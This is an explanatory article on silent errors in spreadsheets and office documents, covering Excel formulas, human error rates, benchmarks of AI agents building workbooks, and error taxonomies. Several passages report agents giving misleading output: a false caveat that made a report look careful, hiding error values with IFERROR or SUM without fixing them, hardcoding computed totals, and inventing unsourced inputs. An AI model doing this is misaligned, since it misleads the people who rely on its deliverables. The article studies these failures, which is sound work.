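# Silent errors in agent-produced spreadsheets and office documents, and how to check for them

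## What a workbook stores and why its errors can stay silent

A spreadsheet program such as Microsoft Excel holds numbers and text in a grid and calculates further numbers from them by formula. Companies, governments and researchers use spreadsheets for budgets, valuations, payrolls and published statistics, and the people who build them make mistakes. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or operating an application, now build and edit spreadsheets too. An agent asked for a forecast returns a workbook with headings, number formats and totals in place, and someone has to decide whether to rely on it. Silent errors make this decision hard because they produce a plausible result and no warning.

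### Cells, formulas and references

An Excel file, called a workbook, contains one or more sheets. Columns are labeled with letters and rows with numbers, so B2 is the cell where column B meets row 2. A cell can hold a constant, which is a number, date or piece of text that somebody entered, or a formula. Formulas begin with an equals sign and calculate a result from constants, other cells and built-in functions such as SUM. The grid normally shows only the result. Selecting a cell displays its formula in the bar above the grid, and Excel's Show Formulas command displays every formula on the sheet in place of its result.

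A small example workbook has two sheets, Inputs and Model. Inputs holds the assumed growth of 5% a quarter in B2 and the assumed cost ratio of 60% in B3. Model uses them to calculate a one-year forecast.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Total |
| 2 | Revenue | 100 | 105 | 110.25 | 115.7625 | 431.0125 |
| 3 | Cost | 60 | 63 | 66.15 | 69.4575 | 258.6075 |
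| 4 | Profit | 40 | 42 | 44.1 | 46.305 | 172.405 |

The only number that anyone typed into this sheet is the opening revenue of 100. Formulas produce the rest:

| | B | C | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (row 2) | 100 | `=B2*(1+Inputs!$B$2)` | `=C2*(1+Inputs!$B$2)` | `=SUM(B2:E2)` |
| Cost (row 3) | `=B2*Inputs!$B$3` | `=C2*Inputs!$B$3` | `=D2*Inputs!$B$3` | `=SUM(B3:E3)` |
| Profit (row 4) | `=B2-B3` | `=C2-C3` | `=D2-D3` | `=F2-F3` |

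The colon in `B2:E2` marks a range, the four cells from B2 to E2. The exclamation mark separates a sheet's name from a cell on that sheet, so `Inputs!$B$2` is the growth rate, while plain `B2` in the same formula is first-quarter revenue on Model, the formula's own sheet. A formula can also refer to a cell in another workbook, which Excel calls a link or external reference. The result then depends on a file the recipient may not have.

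The dollar signs matter when someone copies a formula. Microsoft's *Overview of formulas in Excel* distinguishes relative references, which shift with the formula's position, from absolute references, which stay fixed. When someone copies C2 one column to the right, `B2` becomes `C2`, so each quarter grows from the one before it, while `$B$2` still points at the growth rate. Without the dollar signs, C2 still shows a correct 105, but its copy in D2 takes the growth rate from `Inputs!C2`, which is empty. Excel treats the blank as zero, so revenue stays at 105 for the rest of the year and the total comes to 415 instead of 431.0125. Flat revenue after one quarter of growth is odd, but a forecast might well contain it.

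### What the file stores

For a cell with a formula, the saved file normally contains both the formula and the result from the last time a program calculated it. Microsoft's *Working with Formulas* describes how the sheet's underlying text holds each in its own element. For F2 on Model, the file holds `SUM(B2:E2)` and 431.0125. The result, called the stored value, lets a program open a large workbook without recalculating everything. It is optional, and if it is missing, the program that opens the file has to calculate it.

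A program can read either a workbook's formulas or their stored results. The two may not match, because an edit made outside Excel can leave the stored results missing or out of date.

Excel normally keeps a formula and its stored result consistent. With the default automatic setting, a change to any cell makes Excel recalculate every formula that depends on it. Raising growth on the Inputs sheet from 5% to 6%, for example, changes the total in F2 to 437.4616. If somebody had pasted 431.0125 into F2 as a plain number, the sheet would have looked the same before the change, but the total would not have updated when the quarterly figures did. A number typed or pasted where a formula should be is called a hardcoded value.

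Users can also switch Excel to manual calculation, which leaves old formula results in place until someone recalculates. Opening the file may not update them either. According to Microsoft's *Change formula recalculation, iteration, or precision in Excel*, Excel recalculates every formula when it opens a workbook saved in an earlier version of Excel, but only those that depend on changed cells when the workbook was saved in the current version.

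A correct total can look wrong because Excel calculates with the full number in a cell, not the rounded number it displays. If two cells each contain 10.005, both show $10.01, but their sum shows $20.01 instead of the $20.02 a reader would get by adding the visible figures.

### Error values and silent errors

When Excel cannot evaluate a formula, it puts an error value in the cell. `#REF!` means that the formula refers to a cell that is no longer valid, often because someone deleted it. `#VALUE!` usually means that the formula received the wrong type of data, such as text in an addition. `#NAME?` means that Excel does not recognise a function or name, and `#DIV/0!` means that the formula divides by zero. A formula that refers to a cell with an error value returns the same error. If the growth rate on Inputs turned into `#REF!`, every total on Model would show `#REF!` too, and someone would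 probably notice before sending the sheet to a client.

Excel shows an error value only when it cannot carry out a calculation, so a valid formula that calculates the wrong thing produces no error value. Suppose that F2 reads `=SUM(B2:D2)`, one column short. It returns 315.25, the revenue of three quarters, under the heading for the total. The number has the right format and a believable size. The profit total in F4 depends on F2, so it falls by about two thirds, from 172.405 to 56.6425, although its own formula is correct. The quarterly profits in row 4 still add up to 172.405, but no cell in the workbook compares that sum with F4.

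Microsoft's *Detect formula errors in Excel* lists a rule that compares a formula's range with the filled cells next to it. With background checking on, Excel would put a small triangle in the corner of F2, because E2 holds a number that the sum leaves out. But a user may have switched the rule off or clicked "Ignore Error", and the triangle does not appear in a PDF of the sheet or to a program that reads the file directly. Whether this error is silent therefore depends partly on where the reader opens the file. Even in Excel, F2 still shows 315.25 and F4 still uses it. Microsoft also cautions that its rules do not guarantee an error-free worksheet, and no rule of this kind could detect that growth should have been 4% and not 5%.

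The way a formula is written can determine whether an accidental deletion produces a visible error. Microsoft's *How to correct a #REF! error* gives the example of `=SUM(B2,C2,D2)`, which names each cell separately and returns `#REF!` when a user deletes one of the columns. Microsoft recommends a range, `=SUM(B2:D2)`, which adjusts to the deletion. That is reasonable when the deletion is intended. But on the Model sheet, accidentally deleting the fourth quarter would shrink `SUM(B2:E2)` to `SUM(B2:D2)` and leave 315.25 as the year's revenue, with no error value anywhere on the sheet.

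Text in a column of numbers works in a similar way. In an example from Microsoft's *How to correct a #VALUE! error*, a figure of 1865.00 contains a stray character, so Excel treats it as text and `=E2+E3+E4+E5` returns `#VALUE!`. One of Microsoft's suggested remedies is to use a function such as SUM, which ignores text. This removes the error value but leaves 1,865 out of the total unless someone also repairs the cell. Microsoft says that IFERROR, which replaces any error with a chosen value, hides errors and does not resolve them. An agent trying to clear every error value from a sheet can use either method to make the sheet look cleaner without fixing the underlying problem.

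Silent spreadsheet errors have been publicly reported for decades. Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, classified 121 reported incidents from 1995 to 2026, most of them from an archive kept by the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group. Of these, 71 were ordinary formula errors, data-entry slips or data-handling mistakes. In the oldest of the 71, a tax accountant at Fidelity's Magellan fund left the minus sign off a net capital loss of $1.3 billion. The spreadsheet treated the loss as a gain, so the estimated distribution to shareholders was off by about $2.6 billion, and the fund had to withdraw a dividend it had already announced.

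The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff made an error closer to the short range in F2 in their 2010 paper, which linked high public debt to slow growth. Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin obtained the working spreadsheet and found a formula that averaged rows 30 to 44 when the data ran to row 49. *Errata* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2013) confirmed that a coding error had left five countries out of the post-war averages. The paper's methods were also disputed, so the range error explains only part of the controversy. But the faulty cell showed a growth rate, as expected, and governments had widely cited the paper's finding before anyone outside checked the formula. As Thorne and Collins point out, their collection lacks errors that nobody traced to a spreadsheet, so it can't show how common silent errors are.

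Agents make both silent and visible errors. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on building financial models, reports silent errors such as a payroll-tax payment booked as money coming in, and a loan with 45 quarterly payments instead of 46, which left out the final coupon. It also reports visible failures, including workbooks with every answer cell blank and formulas that turn into `#NAME?` once a program recalculates the file. Before that recalculation, even a normally visible error may not show. Among the strongest agents tested, the Claude and GPT models, 85% of the faulty attempts came from misreading the task or from poor professional judgement, and only 13% from building or delivering the model badly. Misreadings can stay silent because a workbook built on one usually calculates without showing an error.

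*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), which tests agents on business workbooks, describes another kind of error. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote formulas that were conceptually correct, such as book value per share as total equity divided by shares outstanding, but their cell references pointed to the wrong rows. A reviewer who checks only the concept will approve such a formula, because the error shows only when someone traces each reference to its cell.

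### How agents reach the file

An agent can work on a workbook through the application's screen, through an add-in, or through code that edits the file.

An agent that works through the screen looks at screenshots, moves the mouse and types, much as a person would. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that the meaning of a click depends on things the click does not specify, such as which window has the focus, how the layout has shifted and what notification has just appeared. A number can therefore land in the wrong cell. In the original study of OSWorld, a test on real desktop applications, the best agent completed less than 12.2% of the tasks, while humans completed 72.4%. The handicap of working through the screen has since largely gone. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) gave the same model the same tasks through a screen and through a programming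 interface. The scores in four competitions differed by less than four points, and the screen was ahead in two.

An add-in puts the agent in a sidebar inside Excel, with access to the open workbook's formulas and structure. OpenAI released its version as a beta in March 2026 and to all plans that May. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026) stresses that calculations run in Excel itself, so users can trace them. This prevents stored values that no program ever calculated, but Excel still calculates a formula whose range is too short. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advises against using its Excel add-in for final client deliverables without human review or for audit-critical calculations without verification. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* tells users to review formulas, calculations and changed cells before relying on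 them.

An agent that works in code may never open Excel. Anthropic's *Claude can now create and edit files* describes a private computer environment in which the model writes and runs programs that produce the file. A common tool for this is openpyxl, a Python library that reads and writes Excel files directly. *Back to the Future* (2026), which compares programming interfaces for building workbooks, notes that openpyxl does not support macros (small programs saved inside a workbook) and has no equivalent for some Excel objects, so parts of a file can disappear when openpyxl saves it. VBA, Excel's built-in macro language, gives much fuller control but does not run in Excel on the web or in the mobile apps.

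The openpyxl library also doesn't calculate formulas. It writes them and leaves their stored values empty. *HybridCUA* (2026), a system that trains an agent to choose between the screen and the command line, includes instructions to write numbers instead of formulas in spreadsheets because openpyxl won't evaluate the formulas. An agent following those instructions on the Model sheet would correctly calculate 431.0125 and put that number in F2, but the total would not update if someone later changed the growth rate.

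Products mix these routes. For a single request, OpenAI's agent Codex can edit an open workbook through the add-in, run code on local files and, optionally, operate the screen. OpenAI notes that Codex may not control Excel directly every time. The recipient of a finished workbook may not know which route produced it.

### Deliverables and the figures in reports

An agent's deliverable is the file it hands over as the result of a task. Anthropic lists Excel spreadsheets, PowerPoint presentations, Word documents and PDF files among the things Claude can create. Many of these contain figures that began in a spreadsheet. If a Word report gives the year's revenue as 315.25, the reader cannot select the formula, compare the figure with neighbouring quarters, or see the triangle in the corner of F2.

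In a report, a silent error can be a wrong figure, a wrong statement about the data, or an omission. Omissions are hard to see because everything on the page may be true. Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026), in *GDP.xlsx*, gave agents whole workbooks and questions that professionals had written about them, then graded the written answers. One question asked for a table of tenancies whose discounts were ending or whose leases had a break clause that someone could still use. The model Muse Spark 1.3 returned six tenancies, all correct, but missed three that qualified only through a break clause. The workbook recorded those clauses on a separate tab, where a filter hid one of them.

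In another task, GPT 6 Astra recommended two products that looked equally ready on the main status sheet. It added that the workbook did not list who was handling a pending certification. Caveats like this make a report look careful, but this one was false. Another tab listed the responsible party and showed that only one of the two products had clearance.

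## How many errors to expect from people and from agents

Researchers have counted the errors people make in spreadsheets since the early 1990s, mostly in two ways. In a laboratory study, participants build a workbook from a written problem, and the researcher compares the result with a known answer. In a field audit, somebody looks for mistakes in a workbook that an organisation already uses.

### How often people get a formula wrong

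In *Thinking is Bad* (2008), Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii compared studies of spreadsheet errors with a century of research on errors in typing, writing and programming. He concluded that people get 2% to 5% of formulas wrong, but only 0.2% to 0.5% of mechanical actions such as typing a number or pointing at a cell. Programmers get lines of code wrong about as often as spreadsheet users get formulas wrong. Panko takes this as support for the spreadsheet figures, and as a sign that the errors come from human thinking rather than the spreadsheet program.

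Field audits can give lower rates. Stephen Powell, Kenneth Baker and Barry Lawson audited 50 working spreadsheets and found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on how they defined an error. Thorne and Collins put the error rate across this literature at 1% to 5%. That range is a fair guide, but the studies behind it don't all measure the same thing.

Studies differ in which cells they count. Panko's calculation of how errors add up uses root formulas, which someone wrote rather than copied from a neighbouring cell. Other researchers count every formula cell. The Model sheet from the previous section has 14 formula cells and four root formulas: growth in C2, cost in B3, the total in F2 and profit in B4. If someone writes F2 one column short and copies it down to F3, one of the four root formulas is wrong (25%), and two of the 14 formula cells are wrong (14%).

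A study that also counts flaws that have not yet caused a wrong number reports a higher error rate than one that counts only wrong numbers. For example, a growth formula with a hardcoded 5% gives the right result until somebody changes the assumption on the Inputs sheet. Panko calls such flaws qualitative because they are likely to cause a wrong number later.

Field auditors also miss errors because, unlike laboratory researchers, they have no answer key. In experiments where researchers planted errors on purpose, individual inspectors who looked at every formula found only 50% to 60% of them, according to Panko. If field auditors do no better, a measured rate of 1% means a true rate of nearly 2%. Cell error rates also exclude omissions, such as a cost that nobody modelled, because a missing formula is not among the formulas counted.

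### From one formula to a whole workbook

Suppose each formula has the same chance *e* of being wrong, and that one error makes no other error more or less likely. The chance that a given formula is right is 1 − *e*. The chance that all *n* formulas are right is (1 − *e*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one error is

P = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

With an error rate of 1% and 100 formulas, 0.99 to the power of 100 is 0.366, and P is 63.4%. Panko gives these results for other cases:

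| Root formulas | 0.5% wrong | 1% wrong | 2% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.3% | 40.1% |
| 50 | 22.2% | 39.5% | 63.6% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% | 99.4% |
| 500 | 91.8% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Panko's text mistakenly gives the formula as C^N, with C as the error rate, but his table is right. He notes that many people, told that 5% of formulas are wrong, guess a 15% or 20% chance of an error somewhere in the file. At that rate, the chance is already 40% with ten formulas, and corporate workbooks often have hundreds.

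The independence assumption is weak because copying a formula repeats any mistake in it, which is why Panko counts only root formulas. Suppose ten root formulas are each filled across ten columns, making 100 formula cells, and each root formula has a 1% chance of being wrong. Treating all 100 cells as independent gives a 63% chance of at least one error, while treating only the ten root formulas as independent gives 9.6%. Both methods predict one wrong cell on average, but in the second case an error usually makes ten cells wrong at once.

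Counting root formulas is not a complete fix. Copying can introduce an error that the original did not have, as when the missing dollar signs in the previous section made D2 wrong although C2, the formula it was copied from, was correct. Error rates also differ between workbooks because some builders are more error-prone than others. If half of all workbooks had no errors and the other half had a rate of 2%, the average rate would still be 1%, but only 43% of workbooks with 100 root formulas would contain an error, not 63%. An uneven spread of errors always lowers this figure, so the formula tends to overstate the chance that a file contains an error when used with an average rate. For a workbook with several hundred root formulas, the practical advice hardly changes, and it is still reasonable to expect at least one error.

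### Whether an error changes the answer

A cell error rate gives every wrong formula the same weight. The short range in F2 is one wrong formula, and it cuts the year's revenue by 27% and the profit by two thirds. The same error in a memo line that no other cell uses would count equally towards the rate but do no harm.

Powell, Baker and Lawson then estimated the effect of errors in 25 working spreadsheets from five organisations. Many errors changed no number. Others changed a number, but often in an unimportant part of the workbook. The rest sometimes had a substantial effect on key results. I expect the same mixture in most files, so an error in a workbook doesn't necessarily make its answer wrong.

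### What the public failures add

The 121 incidents that Thorne and Collins classified are errors with consequences, at the far end of that mixture. They started from 101 cases in the archive of the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group and added 28 from a structured search of reports from mid-2024 onwards. They then removed duplicates, unconfirmed cases and entries that were not incidents. (They give the number removed as ten, which would leave 119, so one of their counts is off.)

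To sort the cases, they gave ChatGPT a table of the incidents, and it proposed broad themes. They then went through the incidents one by one, moved those that ChatGPT had misplaced and redrew overlapping categories, ending up with twelve. They put each incident into exactly one category, which forced some debatable choices. For example, they counted the British government's failed 2012 competition for the West Coast Main Line rail franchise as a formula error, although it involved a failure of procurement as well as a faulty forecasting model.

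Of the 71 ordinary errors, 35 are in formulas and logic, 19 in data entry and 17 in moving or rearranging data. All three kinds occur in every period from 1995 to 2026. Most are very simple mistakes. In 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced that it had lost about $92 million because someone had entered one date wrongly. In 2026 Sutter County, California, was sent about $105 million in state education money instead of $25 million because a row had shifted in an Excel file.

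Another 32 incidents fall into categories that don't require a calculation error. In 2023, for example, the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom-of-information request with a workbook that had the names, ranks and locations of all 10,799 officers and staff on one of its tabs, a disclosure that checking the arithmetic would not have prevented.

The size of the harm depended mostly on what people used the spreadsheet for. Conviviality, a British drinks group that was already fragile, made a £5.2 million arithmetic error in 2018 that contributed to its collapse. Snyder County, Pennsylvania, made a similar kind of error in 2015, and correcting it revealed about $330,000 of unexpected revenue.

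The collection can't give an error rate, because it lacks errors that nobody traced or made public, and nobody knows how many spreadsheets were in use over the same years. Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reasons. Cases of hidden or embedded data rose from one before 2010 to eight since 2020. That rise may reflect more leaks or more reporting of leaks, and the structured search covered only the most recent years.

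### How often agents get a whole workbook right

Researchers can compare agents by giving every system the same tasks and counting the failures. *SpreadsheetBench 2* contains 321 tasks: 100 in financial modelling, 97 in filling in templates, 100 in debugging and 24 in making charts. Twenty finance professionals spent more than 1,500 hours on them. For each modelling task, an expert built a complete and correct workbook from sources such as company filings, then removed parts of it and wrote an instruction to restore them. Two other experts had to solve the task from the instruction alone. The team dropped about 80 of about 400 candidate tasks. An average modelling task has 15 sheets, 706 words of instructions and 1,164.5 cells that must change.

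The benchmark scores modelling tasks in two ways. The first score is the share of target cells whose calculated values match the expert's solution, averaged over the tasks. Target cells are those whose values or formulas have to change between the starting file and the solution. The second score is stricter, because a task passes only if every cell in the workbook matches. An agent can get every target cell right and still fail because it changed a cell it should have left alone.

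Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models tested, matched 89.69% of target cells in financial modelling and passed 34% of the tasks. By the formula above, if each cell had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a task with more than 1,100 target cells would practically never pass. A 34% pass rate would need an error rate of about 0.09% per cell, roughly a hundredth of the rate observed. The errors must therefore be concentrated in some workbooks, while others have none. The 34 tasks that passed had every target cell right, so the 66 that failed must have matched about 84% on average, which leaves some 180 wrong cells in a task of average size.

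Part of the bunching arises because the scoring compares calculated values. In one example task, the agent's work includes filling in a missing tax line. The correct solution lowers the first forecast year's profit after tax from 28.1 to 18.4 million dollars, and cash flow from operations from 1.5 to −7.7 million. A wrong tax formula would make both figures wrong, even if every later formula was sound. The 10% of target cells that did not match may therefore come from far fewer separate mistakes, so the 10% is not the rate of badly written formulas.

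The template tasks fit the same pattern. They average 66 target cells, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 53% of the tasks. Modelling tasks have about 18 times as many target cells, yet it still passed 34% of those tasks.

These percentages are also imprecise. The benchmark reports no error bars, and with 100 tasks, a score of 34% is compatible with a true rate of about 25% to 44%. GPT-5.2 passed 33% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 31%, so these scores don't show which of the three models is best at financial modelling. Exact matching may also mark some valid alternative solutions as wrong.

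### Why the agents failed

To find the causes, the researchers read a sample of Claude Opus 4.6's failed attempts, defined six types of failure and had the coding agent Claude Code assign a main cause to each attempt. The two most common were insufficient inspection, where the agent edits before looking at enough of the workbook, and wrong target selection, where it applies the right action to the wrong cells. Because an AI system assigned the causes, the ranking is better treated as a strong hint than as a measurement.

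The book-value-per-share case from the previous section involved both. The agent had to fill six groups of empty cells in a banking model. It filled all six from general financial knowledge without checking how similar rows in the workbook worked, and only 3 of 73 target cells came out right. It also filled cells that other formulas relied on being empty, which broke those formulas. One of the cells returned `#VALUE!`, so a reader would at least have had a reason to look more closely.

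An error in a Procter & Gamble model is much harder to notice. The agent had to calculate the ratio of debt to equity, and the row below held a similar ratio whose formula added long-term and short-term borrowings. The agent copied that sum into its own formula, while the expert's solution used only long-term borrowings. In one cell the result was 0.4591 instead of 0.2265. Both are believable ratios, and 88% of the task's target cells were correct. Some analysts include short-term borrowings in this ratio, so the agent's formula is wrong only by the expert's definition. To catch the error, a recipient would have to know which definition the company follows.

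### Newer agents, and which figures can be compared

Claude Opus 4.6 is no longer a leading model. In June 2026 it led the official leaderboard of *SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues) with 34.89% across all task types, though the newest entries dated from March. *从表格到教育医疗，国产垂类AI正跑赢国际大厂？* (张, 2026) reports that by September an agent from the Chinese office software maker WPS had reached 50.86%. The article gives no breakdown by task type, so it is unclear whether the gain was in financial modelling.

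Two other tests, which both ask agents to build financial models in Excel, cover newer AI models but give very different results. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) with 76.67%. In the same month, the best agent on *MBABench-2.0*, which also judges whether a financial model is easy to modify and audit, passed 16% of 101 tasks. These scores can't be compared with each other, or with the 34%, to show progress or decline.

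Comparing agents with people is harder still, because the familiar numbers have different units:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 2% to 5% wrong (Panko) | Formulas that people wrote |
| 0.8% to 1.8% wrong (Powell, Baker and Lawson) | All formula cells in working files, as far as auditors found the errors |
| 10% wrong (*SpreadsheetBench 2*) | Target cells whose values did not match, including knock-on effects |
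| 66% failed (*SpreadsheetBench 2*) | Whole financial modelling tasks with any cell that did not match |

The 10% and 2% figures don't show that agents are five times as error-prone as people. Comparing the 66% with the finding that most working spreadsheets contain errors doesn't show that agents are better either, because organisations had used and corrected those spreadsheets, and nobody had compared them cell by cell with an expert's solution.

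A fair comparison gives people and agents the same tasks and the same scoring, and a few such comparisons exist for narrower work. The first SpreadsheetBench, with 912 questions that users had asked on Excel forums, has a score for human experts. In June 2026, *WPS AI Excel Agent tops the SpreadsheetBench leaderboard, surpassing Microsoft and OpenAI* (GMT8 Press, 2026) reported that the WPS agent was the first to beat that score, with 73.46%. Taktile (2026), a software company that tests agents on entering borrowers' financial statements into a lender's standard format, reports that human underwriters get about 89% of fields right on the same data. The underwriters made typing errors, overlooked notes in the statements and applied ambiguous guidelines inconsistently. Claude Opus 4.6's share of target cells is almost the same, but it was measured on different work.

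## Sorting errors by kind and by the trace they leave

An error rate helps a recipient decide how much checking a workbook needs, but not what to look for. A mistyped number and a formula built on a wrong idea leave different evidence in the file, and a cost that nobody modelled may leave none. Researchers have been sorting spreadsheet errors into kinds since the 1990s. Kulesz and Wagner note in *Asheetoxy* (2018) that they have produced dozens of classifications but no commonly accepted one, partly because they built them for different purposes.

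### Mechanical, logic and omission errors

Raymond Panko and Richard Halverson published a widely used classification of spreadsheet errors in 1996. They wanted to show by experiment that errors which change numbers are common and hard to find. Their classification calls an error quantitative if it makes a final value wrong, unlike the qualitative flaws described earlier (Panko, 2008, *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*).

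Quantitative errors divide into three kinds. A mechanical error is a slip in typing or in pointing to a cell, such as entering growth of 50% instead of 5% on the Inputs sheet. In a logic error, the builder chooses the wrong method or writes the wrong formula for the right method, for example by treating the quarterly 5% as an annual rate and dividing it by four. An omission is something the task required but the workbook lacks, such as a tax row.

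Panko and Halverson tested the scheme on 209 quantitative errors in student workbooks. They classified the errors separately and disagreed about only one, made by three students who had added expenses to revenues to get income. On the Model sheet this would be `=B2+B3` in B4, which gives a first-quarter profit of 160 instead of 40. One researcher called it a logic error and the other a mechanical one, and they settled on mechanical. The formula looks the same whether the student pressed the wrong key or misunderstood income. The two researchers also invented the categories, so their near-perfect agreement is weak evidence that other people would agree.

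### Planning and execution errors

In 2010 Panko and Salvatore Aurigemma revised the scheme to classify errors by when they occur. An error made before the builder starts to fill a cell is a planning error, and one made while entering the planned content is an execution error. They also separated blameless errors from deliberate violations, such as fraud.

Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, argue that planning errors happen in the builder's head and may leave no trace on the sheet. For example, someone who mistakenly believes that each quarter's cost depends on the previous quarter's revenue will write a formula on that basis and copy it across the row, so every cell will be wrong but consistent with its neighbours.

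They applied the revision to 44 student forecasts and classified 81 of the 97 errors (84%) as planning errors and 16 as execution errors. They also mention four errors that they could not classify, although 81 and 16 already add up to 97. Panko had applied the older scheme to what seems to be the same set of forecasts and got a different breakdown, with 41% of errors counted as mechanical, 28% as logic and 21% as omissions.

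Much of the gap probably comes from memory errors. Panko split the mechanical errors into slips of hand or eye, which made up 19% of all errors, and lapses of memory, which made up 22%. Many of the lapses occurred while students were reading two years of unit costs for labour and materials. A student who misremembers a cost makes the mistake before typing in the cell, so a coder could reasonably call it a planning error. The "84% planning errors" figure therefore needs to be quoted with its definition.

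Task difficulty matters too. In *Applying an Error Taxonomy to Examine Inexperienced Spreadsheet Users’ Planning and Execution Errors*, 11 trainees made more execution errors than planning errors on easy tasks. Two judges scored their work and agreed closely after refining the categories.

### Rajalingham's tree

*Classification of Spreadsheet Errors* (Rajalingham, Chadwick and Knight, 2008; first presented in 2000) sorts errors into categories intended to suggest how to prevent or detect each kind. It divides quantitative errors into accidental errors and errors in reasoning, then divides accidental errors by who made them (the developer, the person entering data or the person interpreting the output) and by whether that person omitted, altered or duplicated something.

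Errors in reasoning come from gaps in subject knowledge or gaps in spreadsheet knowledge. Using reducing-balance depreciation where the accounts require the straight-line method is an error of the first kind. An error of the second kind appeared in a survey that had students fill in a column headed "Average Wage". Over 80% applied the AVERAGE function to basic and overtime wages, when they should have divided total wages by the number of staff. The result is a believable amount of money, so it doesn't look out of place in the column.

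The tree also covers cases that the original Panko and Halverson scheme left out. An outdated exchange rate is a "temporal" error. A person who sorts some columns of a table without the columns beside them makes an interpretation error, even if the workbook was correct until then. Agents can also make interpretation errors when they turn workbooks into reports.

Purser and Chadwick (2008), in *Does an awareness of differing types of spreadsheet errors aid end-users*, found that more than 85% of the spreadsheet users they surveyed also built the spreadsheets. They dropped the distinction between developers and users and cut a later version of the tree from thirteen categories to ten. The same simplification suits agents, since one agent often enters the data, writes the formulas and reports the result.

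### Where coders disagree

The longest-running disagreement is over how to classify hardcoded values, such as 431.0125 pasted over the total in F2. One coder can call this a qualitative error because the bottom line is correct, while another can call it quantitative because the workbook now gives wrong results for new inputs. Kulesz and Wagner add that the cell has effectively become an input but doesn't look like one.

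*An Investigation of the Incidence and Effect of Spreadsheet Errors* (Blayney, 2008) compares how researchers treat numbers typed directly into formulas. Panko's studies did not report them, Rajalingham classed them only as qualitative errors, and Stephen Powell and Kenneth Baker called them a common source of errors. Blayney's marking program for accounting students changes the data and checks whether the answer updates to match. Students complained when it rejected answers that were correct for the figures they had been given, but this is the right test for any workbook that will be reused.

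"Omission" also has two meanings. Panko and Halverson use it for a requirement missing from the spreadsheet, which a reader is unlikely to detect by looking at the sheet. Powell, Baker and Barry Lawson use it for a formula that points to a blank cell, which anyone can see by selecting the formula. Two audits that both report omissions could therefore have counted different kinds of error.

Most schemes sort errors by cause, but a finished file rarely shows the cause. Kulesz and Wagner describe a travel-expenses sheet whose hotel total leaves out the row for water. The user may have selected the wrong range, thought that water did not belong in the total, or wanted to lower the refund and disguise it as a mistake. Kulesz and Wagner therefore sort errors by what an observer can find. A "fault" is a defect that could make a result wrong, and a "failure" is a fault that has done so. The water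 charge in their example is zero, so the sheet has a fault but no failure until somebody enters a charge.

They tested their terms by asking seven software researchers to label 12 passages from press reports of spreadsheet disasters. For 11 passages, at least four of the seven chose compatible labels. This is modest support, because for three of those passages the shared label was only "anomaly", which covers anything potentially bad in a spreadsheet.

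Some tests of agents also sort errors by what is visible. For its debugging tasks, *SpreadsheetBench 2* plants six kinds of error: constants inside formulas, error values, broken references between sheets, wrong signs, misused relative and absolute references, and mixed units. An inspector can point to each of these in a cell. The list leaves out missing rows and wrong definitions, which leave the least evidence, so an agent that repairs all six kinds may still be poor at finding them.

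### What changes when an agent does the work

Typing slips should be less common in agents' work, because an agent that works in code does not retype figures by hand. The nearest equivalent is taking the wrong figure from a table. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) calls these data referencing errors and describes two forms. A model may cite a value that does not match the table, by confusing rows or columns or by making the value up. Or it may leave out part of a set it was supposed to cover, as when a model listed every row of a table except the one for "Oct 23". Both are more like the students' lapses over unit costs than like typing slips.

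The most detailed breakdown of agents' errors by cause comes from Dong, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *FINCH*, a benchmark of 172 finance and accounting workflows. Many come from the archive of the collapsed energy company Enron, where the researchers matched emails and successive versions of spreadsheets to recover what employees had been trying to do. Human evaluators passed 38.4% of the workflows attempted by GPT 5.1 Pro and 25.0% of those attempted by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers then read the records of the failed attempts and gave each one a main cause. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the shares were:

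| Cause | Share of failures | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formula reasoning | 35% | The agent misread the business logic in existing formulas or derived a wrong new one |
| Data retrieval | 25% | It took data from the wrong sheet, table, row or column |
| Code generation | 25% | Its script did not run or did not fit the layout of the sheet |
| Task misunderstanding | 10% | It missed context in the files and misread what the task required |
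| Data rendering | 5% | It produced a faulty chart, format or report, or a new file instead of an edited one |

Errors in logic persist through the work that follows. In one pricing sheet, a column's heading suggested a daily measure of exposure to gas prices, but its formula showed that it dealt with payment timing over 55 days. An agent that relies on headings and displayed values will misuse such a column in every later step. Errors in formula reasoning and misunderstandings of the task, the categories closest to planning errors, together make up 45% of the failures.

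The shares count only the first clear error in each workflow, so they leave out anything that went wrong later. The researchers had no category for omissions, which may be counted under retrieval or misunderstanding. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may fail in different proportions. Still, the researchers could read a record of what the agent did, an advantage over anyone who classifies human errors from finished files. A recipient who has the agent's log can do the same.

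Code errors have no good counterpart in the older schemes. A script that crashes may leave no file, which is obvious, but one that starts reading the data one row too high can fill a whole column with the wrong records.

Three other things that agents do fit the human categories badly:

- **Pasting in a correct number.** The older schemes describe a user who overwrites a formula, but when an agent writes in a total that it calculated in code, there may never have been one. *MBABench* (2026), a test of agents on finance spreadsheets, reports a partial version: an agent typed the ratio 0.26 into its formulas for overhead costs instead of pointing to the assumptions table. Every value may be correct, yet a client who asked for a working model has not received one.
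- **Inventing an input.** Suppose the source documents give no cost ratio and the agent enters 60% to complete the forecast. The number is neither a typing slip nor, as far as anyone can tell, fraud. All the file shows is a constant with no source.
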